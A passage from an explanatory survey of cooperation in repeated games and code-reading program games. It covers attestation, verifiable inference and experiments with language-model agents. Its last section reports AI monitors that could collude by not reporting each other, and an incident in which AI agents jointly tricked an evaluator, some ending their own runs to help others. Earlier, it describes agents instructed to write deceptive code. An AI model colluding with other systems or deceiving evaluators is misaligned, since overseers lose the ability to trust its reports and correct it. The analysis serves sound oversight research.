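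*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) says a general folk theorem for private monitoring took so long to find mainly because players lack a common signal. In 1998 Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved a version in which players tell each other what they have seen, and Takuo Sugaya later proved one without communication.

A simpler approach is to make each player's guesses about the other irrelevant. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) describes this as a belief-free equilibrium, in which each player's plan would remain optimal even if that player learned everything the other had seen. A forgiving version of tit for tat has this property in the running example. Suppose Column cooperates after an apparent cooperation, and also forgives an apparent defection with probability *g*. If Column never misperceives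 anything, Row pays 1 by cooperating and makes Column's cooperation in the next round more likely by 1 − *g*, which is worth 3δ(1 − *g*). Row therefore has a reason to cooperate if

*g* ≤ 1 − 1 / (3δ)

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives this limit as 1 − *c* / (*b*δ) for any cost *c* and benefit *b*. A very patient player can forgive almost two defections out of three, the same rate that *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives for generous tit for tat.

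If each player misreads the other's action one time in ten, cooperating raises the chance of being seen to cooperate only from 10% to 90%, so at δ = 0.9 the highest rate of forgiveness falls to about 54%. If Column forgives at exactly this rate, Row expects the same total from cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened before and whatever Column believes. Row is therefore willing to forgive at the same rate, and the two strategies are in equilibrium. In the long run, the players cooperate in about 93% of rounds. With ordinary tit for tat and the same errors, they would cooperate only half the time, because each misreading starts a new series of retaliations.

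This equilibrium depends on the players being exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If δ is slightly higher than they thought, each strictly prefers to cooperate and has no reason to retaliate. The problem is general when, given the players' actions, one player's errors reveal nothing about the other's. Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma under this condition in 2004, but *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that both players must defect in every round if the same strategies have to remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor.

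Experiments suggest that people cope with noise better than this result implies. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared accurate information about past actions with noisy information that was either public or private. Participants sustained cooperation in all three conditions and used more lenient and more complex strategies when the information was noisy. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added noise to the actions instead, so a participant who chose to cooperate might defect by accident. When cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many tried to restore cooperation after punishing.

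*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies players who take turns moving. It reports that other players can exploit a forgiving strategy if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and that forgiveness fails in a population dominated by exploiters.

When cooperation relies on reputation, third parties' errors matter too. In Pal and colleagues' model, everyone watches every interaction but has some chance of misreading each action they aren't involved in. The next table applies the model's formula to a group of 50 with the payoffs of the running example. Here δ is the chance that a given pair will meet again.

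| Observers' error rate | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation through reputation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.08 |
| 34% | 0.93 |
| 35% | None |

Reputation needs far less repetition than the 1/3 required for direct retaliation, but it collapses abruptly at an error rate of about one third. At that rate, cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability of a favourable judgement by 1/3. A favourable judgement is worth 3, so the expected benefit only just covers the cost of cooperating, which is 1.

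Errors can also spread when each observer keeps a private opinion. Suppose Ann helps Bob, but Cara mistakenly believes that Ann refused. Cara later declines to help Ann and thinks this is justified. Dan saw Ann help Bob, so he concludes that Cara behaved badly. A single error has damaged two reputations, and the group disagrees about both. The rule that excuses justified punishment works only if people agree about who deserves it.

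### Learning, repair and secrecy

To retaliate, a player must be able to see its partner's past actions, but it doesn't need access to the partner's workings. It can use tit for tat against a person, a firm or a machine that nobody understands. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes a simulated player that starts with uncertain beliefs about others and updates them as it observes what they do. In a group of ten that included selfish and altruistic players, it quickly learned each player's type, even though no pair interacted more than once.

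Repeated play also gives players a chance to correct mistakes. If two programs misread each other in a single play, the players lose the 2 from cooperating and can't recover it. In a repeated game they can return to cooperation after a short punishment, or change strategy once they know more about each other. Nowak describes another strategy that repairs mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two players use it and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. In the running example, the strategy requires a δ of at least 1/2, because the accidental defector gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later.

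Players in a repeated game can also keep their reasoning secret. A supplier reveals what it delivered, but not the lowest price it would have accepted or the weaknesses in its systems. A bargaining program that the other side can read may reveal both. But repetition does require some loss of privacy. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers signals that are differentially private, meaning that one player's action barely changes the probability of anything others observe. In large games with such signals, defection is hard to detect, so players can do little more than play an approximate equilibrium of the stage game in every round.

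Reading a program also takes computing time, which can break an equilibrium even if it lowers payoffs only slightly. Suppose reading the other program lowers a player's payoff by *k*. When two DupocBots play each other, each player gets 2 − *k*. If Row switches to a program that cooperates without reading anything, Column's DupocBot still cooperates and Row gets the full 2, so the pair of DupocBots is no longer an equilibrium. Two CliqueBots, however, remain in equilibrium as long as *k* is no more than 2, because a program that skips the comparison has a different text and the other CliqueBot defects against it.

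### Proving that the inspected code is the code that runs

All of this assumes that Row really runs the program Column has inspected. One way to provide evidence of this is remote attestation, which uses a protected area of a processor called a trusted execution environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the method. Applied to Row and Column, it works as follows:

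1. Row's processor loads the program into the protected area and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code or its configuration changes.
2. Column sends a fresh random number, so that Row can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that Column can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
4. Column checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

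In a program game, both players have to do this. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that lets protected areas on Intel and AMD processors verify each other. According to the paper, the protection also holds against the hardware's owner, which matters here because Row is the person most likely to tamper with Row's program. Ordinary digital credentials don't provide this assurance, because an AI agent can present valid ones while running a compromised model (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

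The evidence is only as reliable as the hardware, the manufacturer's signing system and the list of approved hashes. If someone finds a way to forge reports, *q* drops for every player who relies on them, and a large temptation may again make defection worthwhile.

A hash identifies a program without describing what it does. Comparing hashes is enough for CliqueBot, which only has to check that both players have the same program, but it doesn't show whether an unfamiliar secret program will cooperate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests auditing the secret code inside a protected area and attaching the result to the code's hash. Column can then check that the running program's hash matches the audited one, without seeing the code.

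Zero-knowledge proofs offer another way to check a secret program. They let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a proof about code doesn't show that the other agent is running that code. A proof about each output avoids this problem. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a provider publishes a hash of a neural network's parameters, then sends each answer with a proof that those parameters produced it. The parameters stay secret, and the size of the proof doesn't grow with the model. The paper demonstrates the method on a large language model under the name ZK-DeepSeek.

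Such proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. It proposes a faster check in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. This takes milliseconds, but it relies on statistical differences between models instead of checking every step. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance methods, concludes that full proofs work for small models but remain too computationally demanding for the largest ones. It also finds that none of the four vendors it examined offers full proofs.

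Column can't use either method to predict how a neural network will behave. A valid proof shows that a particular network produced a particular output, but Column needs to know the output before it cooperates. If Column can't predict it from the parameters, it has to rely on tests, which the network may recognise.

The program also has to carry out Row's action itself. If the action is a payment, one solution is to keep the only key that authorises it inside the protected area. Row could still switch off the machine, so Column's program must not complete its own payment until Row can no longer stop the payment from Row's program.

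## Which equilibrium is reached: evolution and experiments with AI agents

Players who observe each other perfectly may still all defect, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of both repeated games and program games. The equilibrium they reach depends on their starting strategies and how they change them. Researchers have studied this by letting strategies compete in simulated populations and by having language models play the games.

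### Competition in repeated games

Robert Axelrod's tournaments were an early test of which strategies do well against a varied field. In the first, 14 submitted programs played each other for 200 rounds. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit for tat won again among 62 programs. It can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the opponent. It won by cooperating steadily with many different programs, while more aggressive entries got caught in mutual retaliation.

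Axelrod also simulated a population in which each strategy's share grew with its score. Some exploitative strategies spread at first, then declined as the programs they exploited died out. Tit for tat became the most common.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses it. A strategy can win tournaments without being evolutionarily stable. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that doesn't randomise) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough. Suppose, for example, that two rare strategies appear in a population that plays tit for tat. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. The table gives the total payoff of the strategy on the left, with the payoffs of the running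 example and δ = 0.9.

| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| **Tit for two tats** | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| **Suspicious tit for tat** | 11.1 | 21 | 0 |

Tit for two tats does as well as tit for tat against the majority. It does better against the suspicious strategy because it overlooks the opening defection and cooperates in every round, while tit for tat sets off alternating retaliations. Tit for two tats therefore spreads. As it becomes common, the suspicious strategy spreads too, because it scores 21 against tit for two tats.

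### Competition among readable programs

Programs that read each other can be evolutionarily stable. If nearly everyone submits CliqueBot, no other program can spread, even with the help of other rare programs. If programs other than CliqueBot make up a share *m* of the population, each has an average payoff of at most 3*m*, while CliqueBot averages at least 2(1 − *m*), so CliqueBot does better as long as *m* is below 40%. Equally cooperative programs that are written differently can't spread either, so a population may be stuck with whichever version became common first.

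DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, leaves more room for other programs. Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to study how it fares against the seven other programs in their library when all the programs can read one another. In this standard model, a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

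The equilibria among the eight programs fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2. The second is a single equilibrium in which players randomise among three programs, both cooperate 61% of the time, and each averages 1.5. In the third, everyone defects.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random. All of them ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them, it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a simpler conditional program, which cooperates with any opponent that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

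A short calculation suggests why defection did so badly. If a share *x* of the population uses DupocBot and the rest always defect, DupocBots average 2*x* and defectors average 0, so DupocBots spread from any starting share, however small. In a repeated game, tit for tat loses 1 to each defector in the first round, so it spreads only if its share is above about 6% at δ = 0.9, or 50% at δ = 0.5. These thresholds match the confidence in a partner that grim trigger requires. The simulations don't explain where the first DupocBots would come from, since every starting population already contained some.

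The result held up fairly well when Duclaux and colleagues changed the list of programs. Removing one program made no difference. When they added two programs that each cooperate with every program except one, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of them defects only against DupocBot, which puts DupocBot at a disadvantage without harming other cooperators. The figure returned to 100% when they also added two programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. One of these cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It acts the same as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but the program that targets DupocBot cooperates with it.

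These figures, like the transparency thresholds, are based on the assumption that proofs of a failed search are too long for the programs to find. If the proofs are short enough to find, then with the original eight programs, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended.

### The danger of unconditional cooperators

In both repeated games and program games, players who would retaliate against defection earn the same as players who never would, as long as everyone cooperates. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common by chance, until defectors can profit by exploiting them.

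If a share *x* of players in a program game cooperate unconditionally and the rest use DupocBot, a defector gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 0 from each DupocBot, for an average of 3*x*. When *x* is above 2/3, this exceeds the 2 from cooperating. This threshold matches the equilibria Duclaux and colleagues found, in which unconditional cooperators make up at most two thirds of the population.

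In a repeated game with grim trigger or tit for tat in place of DupocBot, a defector also gets 3 in the first round against a conditional cooperator. The limit is then

*x* ≤ 1 − 1 / (3δ)

or 63% at δ = 0.9 and 33% at δ = 0.5. The same formula limits how often a player can forgive a defection, because in both cases it sets the proportion of defections that can go unpunished. Populations in a program game can therefore tolerate slightly more unconditional cooperators, though the difference disappears as δ approaches 1.

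Replicator dynamics leaves out chance, so in the simulations a population that has settled on full cooperation never drifts past the limit. Real populations might. If reading code reduces an agent's payoff at all, a population can pass the limit without drift, because unconditional cooperators avoid that loss and steadily gain on DupocBots.

Inspection offers a remedy, because a program can identify an unconditional cooperator by reading its code. In a repeated game, a player can do so only by defecting and seeing what happens, which risks retaliation if the guess is wrong. PrudentBot reads the code and defects against unconditional cooperators, but still cooperates with programs like DupocBot, at least when proofs can be of any length. It earns 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 2 from every other program, so it spreads until the unconditional cooperators are gone.

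### Language models in one-shot dilemmas

Language models can play by any rules stated in words, so researchers can test the same players under several mechanisms. Most of these experiments test repetition, reputation or binding agreements such as contracts. Only one described here has language models write programs that can read each other's code.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. For a baseline without any mechanism, the models played four one-shot games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game for three players, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. All defected almost every time except GPT-4o,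 the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in every game but the public goods game.

Models can behave quite differently when the dilemma is presented as a realistic story. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 490 prisoner's dilemmas based on risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Cooperation rates ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, with an average of 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of the stories and GPT-5.2 in 59%, though both had nearly always defected in the games of Tewolde and colleagues. Those games instructed models to maximise points, which may account for much of this gap. The instruction also makes them the better test of whether a mechanism gives self-interested players a reason to cooperate.

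### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism to the same games:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent history. In a second version, they also see the histories of that partner's past partners.
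- **A mediator.** Players can let a third party act for them. Everyone knows in advance how it will act, depending on who delegates.
- **A contract.** Players agree on payments between themselves that depend on their actions.

For mediators and contracts, each model proposed one, all the models voted, and the winning proposal took effect.

Mediators and contracts both bind the players without code inspection. In the running example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This would resemble the flexible lawyers in the divorce example, except that the mediator responds only to whether the other player has delegated and doesn't read that player's strategy. A contract changes the payoffs. If a player who defects alone has to pay the other 2, each gets 1. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the other player does.

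The models' cooperation rates can be calculated from their average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. A similar calculation works for the public goods game. For all four games together, the table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column gives this share after replicator dynamics had made the more successful models more common.

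| Mechanism | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Share of gain, all games | Share of gain after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 41% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with past partners' histories | 36% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

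Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't predict these differences. Repetition did much worse with three players than with two. One likely reason is that a player who punishes a free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the other contributor.

Reputation was the weakest mechanism, as it was in Duffy and Ochs's experiment with people who changed partners every round. The models often defected against partners who had just defected, but they didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. They also cooperated less when the game was more likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts. With fixed partners, raising the probability of continuing from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. That is less surprising, because the critical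 discount factor in this prisoner's dilemma is 1/2, and all the probabilities tested were above it.

Selection almost eliminated the differences among repetition, mediators and contracts. Under these mechanisms, models that cooperated with each other earned the most and displaced models that handled the rules badly. GPT-4o, for instance, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was clearly better. Without a mechanism, selection removed the models that sometimes cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this analysis for reputation, because partners change constantly and a model's payoff doesn't come from one opponent.

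### Contracts that agents negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements that take time to carry out. Two copies of the same language model move across a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips to reach the goal. They can promise to supply the chips for each other's later steps, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

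On average, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Both players reached the goal in 60% of games.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before they moved. In one version, a language model acting as judge turned the agreement into structured data listing which player would pay for which squares. Once both players had accepted it, the game made the payments automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

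The form of the contract mattered. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic one, and only 46% when the judge had to interpret the negotiation afresh at each move. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough to reach the goal. When the judge interpreted the contract, players were less willing to make the extra trades they still needed, and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade.

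On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's.

Both players can read these contracts, but the experiment tests enforcement rather than code inspection, because the contract controls certain payments without any check on how either player decides what to do.

### Agents that write programs for each other to read

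Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested code inspection. They first checked whether language models can understand strategic programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when meaningless strings replaced nearly every name in the code. Models had more trouble with programs that randomise.

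With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a program that raises no false alarms has to recognise at least half of all defectors to deter defection. The models' overall accuracy is well above half, but it isn't the rate at which they catch defectors, and these 239 strategies weren't written to mislead a reader.

In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of the dilemma against each other. Each program received the other's code as input. The agents could then review the opponent's last program and the results and write a new program, for ten cycles in total. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

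The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The agents with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and lost only moderately to the deceptive agents and the simple payoff maximisers. Under replicator dynamics, populations in the repeated dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the payoff maximisers took over.

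The programs examined each other's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. In the repeated dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and the agents ended up with variants of tit for tat that responded to the opponent's past moves. The agents still adapted to each other by rewriting their programs between cycles. The experiment varied the agents' instructions but not whether their programs were readable, so it doesn't show how much of the cooperation was due to inspection.

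### Learning to respond to another player's parameters

Many AI systems learn by gradually adjusting numerical parameters and don't write programs at all. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, developed a version of code inspection for such learners. Each player has one parameter, θ, and cooperates with probability

σ(θ_own + γθ_other)

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coupling γ is the weight a player gives to the other's parameter compared with its own. If γ is 0, neither player responds to the other.

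Each player repeatedly changes its parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. In the running example, suppose both parameters start near 0 and Row raises its parameter slightly. Row becomes more likely to cooperate, which costs it 1 per unit of added probability. Column's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much, which is worth 3γ to Row. Row therefore learns to cooperate if

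γ > 1/3

and otherwise learns to defect. The threshold is again 1/3, because the other player's response has to return at least the 1 that cooperating costs. In simulations of four standard games, the players switched to cooperation close to the value that the theory predicts.

The players in this basic version can't choose γ, so neither can benefit from the other's responsiveness while refusing to respond. Todorov and colleagues also tested neural networks that learned how strongly to respond as well as what to do. The networks reached high joint payoffs if they started with a coupling above the threshold, but if they started with no sensitivity to either parameter, they often failed to find cooperation even though they were capable of it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a similar 2020 finding that transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning didn't converge to cooperative equilibria.

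### Combining repetition with inspection

The cycles in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment combine repetition with mutual transparency. A program can respond to the other program's code immediately, and its author can respond to the results in the next cycle. Combining the two mechanisms could remove weaknesses that each has alone.

Repetition can help players agree on a program. Suppose Row and Column get 0 because their versions of CliqueBot differ in wording. If they can see each other's code and play again, one of them can copy the other's text. If both copy, they swap programs and get 0 again. Each can instead toss a coin to decide whether to copy or keep the old text. The texts then match half the time, so on average they need two more plays, including the successful one. The agents with cooperative instructions sometimes copied the main logic of their opponents' programs.

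Reading an opponent's code can protect cooperation in the last round, because a program that finds a planned final defection can punish it from the start. The agents in the experiment gave up this protection when they turned to simple variants of tit for tat.

An agent that can revise its program can also study its opponent's last program and write a new one that exploits a weakness in it. The opponent's next program can detect this only if it reads the new code when the two programs run, so showing players each other's old programs does not replace letting the programs read each other.

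### Cooperation at other people's expense

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma cover only the players. If the players are competing firms and cooperating means charging a high price, cooperation harms their customers. The mechanisms that help players cooperate can then support a cartel.

A customer can sometimes break up a cartel that depends on repetition. Suppose a city awards a contract every year, two firms face the payoffs of the running example each time, and each firm values next year's payoffs at 0.8 of this year's. The firms can keep their prices high, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 1/3. If the city awards one contract every ten years, the discount factor between contracts falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the firms have a reason to undercut each other. Keeping bids secret also helps, because it makes cheating harder to detect.

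Neither measure works reliably against bidding programs that read each other's code, because such programs can keep prices high even in a single auction. The customer would have to stop the programs from reading each other's code or let the firms change their bids afterwards.

Collusion through programs can leave clearer evidence than repetition does. Firms that collude through repetition may leave only a pattern of high prices and occasional price wars, which an investigator could mistake for changes in demand. If a program bids high only when its rival's program does the same, that rule is written in its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that regulators could audit such programs. But requiring firms to publish their code would also let competitors read it, which could enable collusion. Disclosing the code only to the regulator would avoid this.

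Duclaux and colleagues discuss a similar problem in AI safety. Some methods for supervising AI systems rely on one system to point out another's mistakes or report its misconduct. If each system is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither does, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which they cooperate by staying silent. Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports on an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

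Pairing the systems differently for each task and keeping no record would remove the threat of later retaliation, through which repetition supports collusion. These measures would not stop collusion between systems that can predict each other's behaviour from their code or a shared origin. In the simulations with limited transparency, full cooperation was impossible when programs knew too little about each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore argue that developers should control how much such systems can learn about one another.
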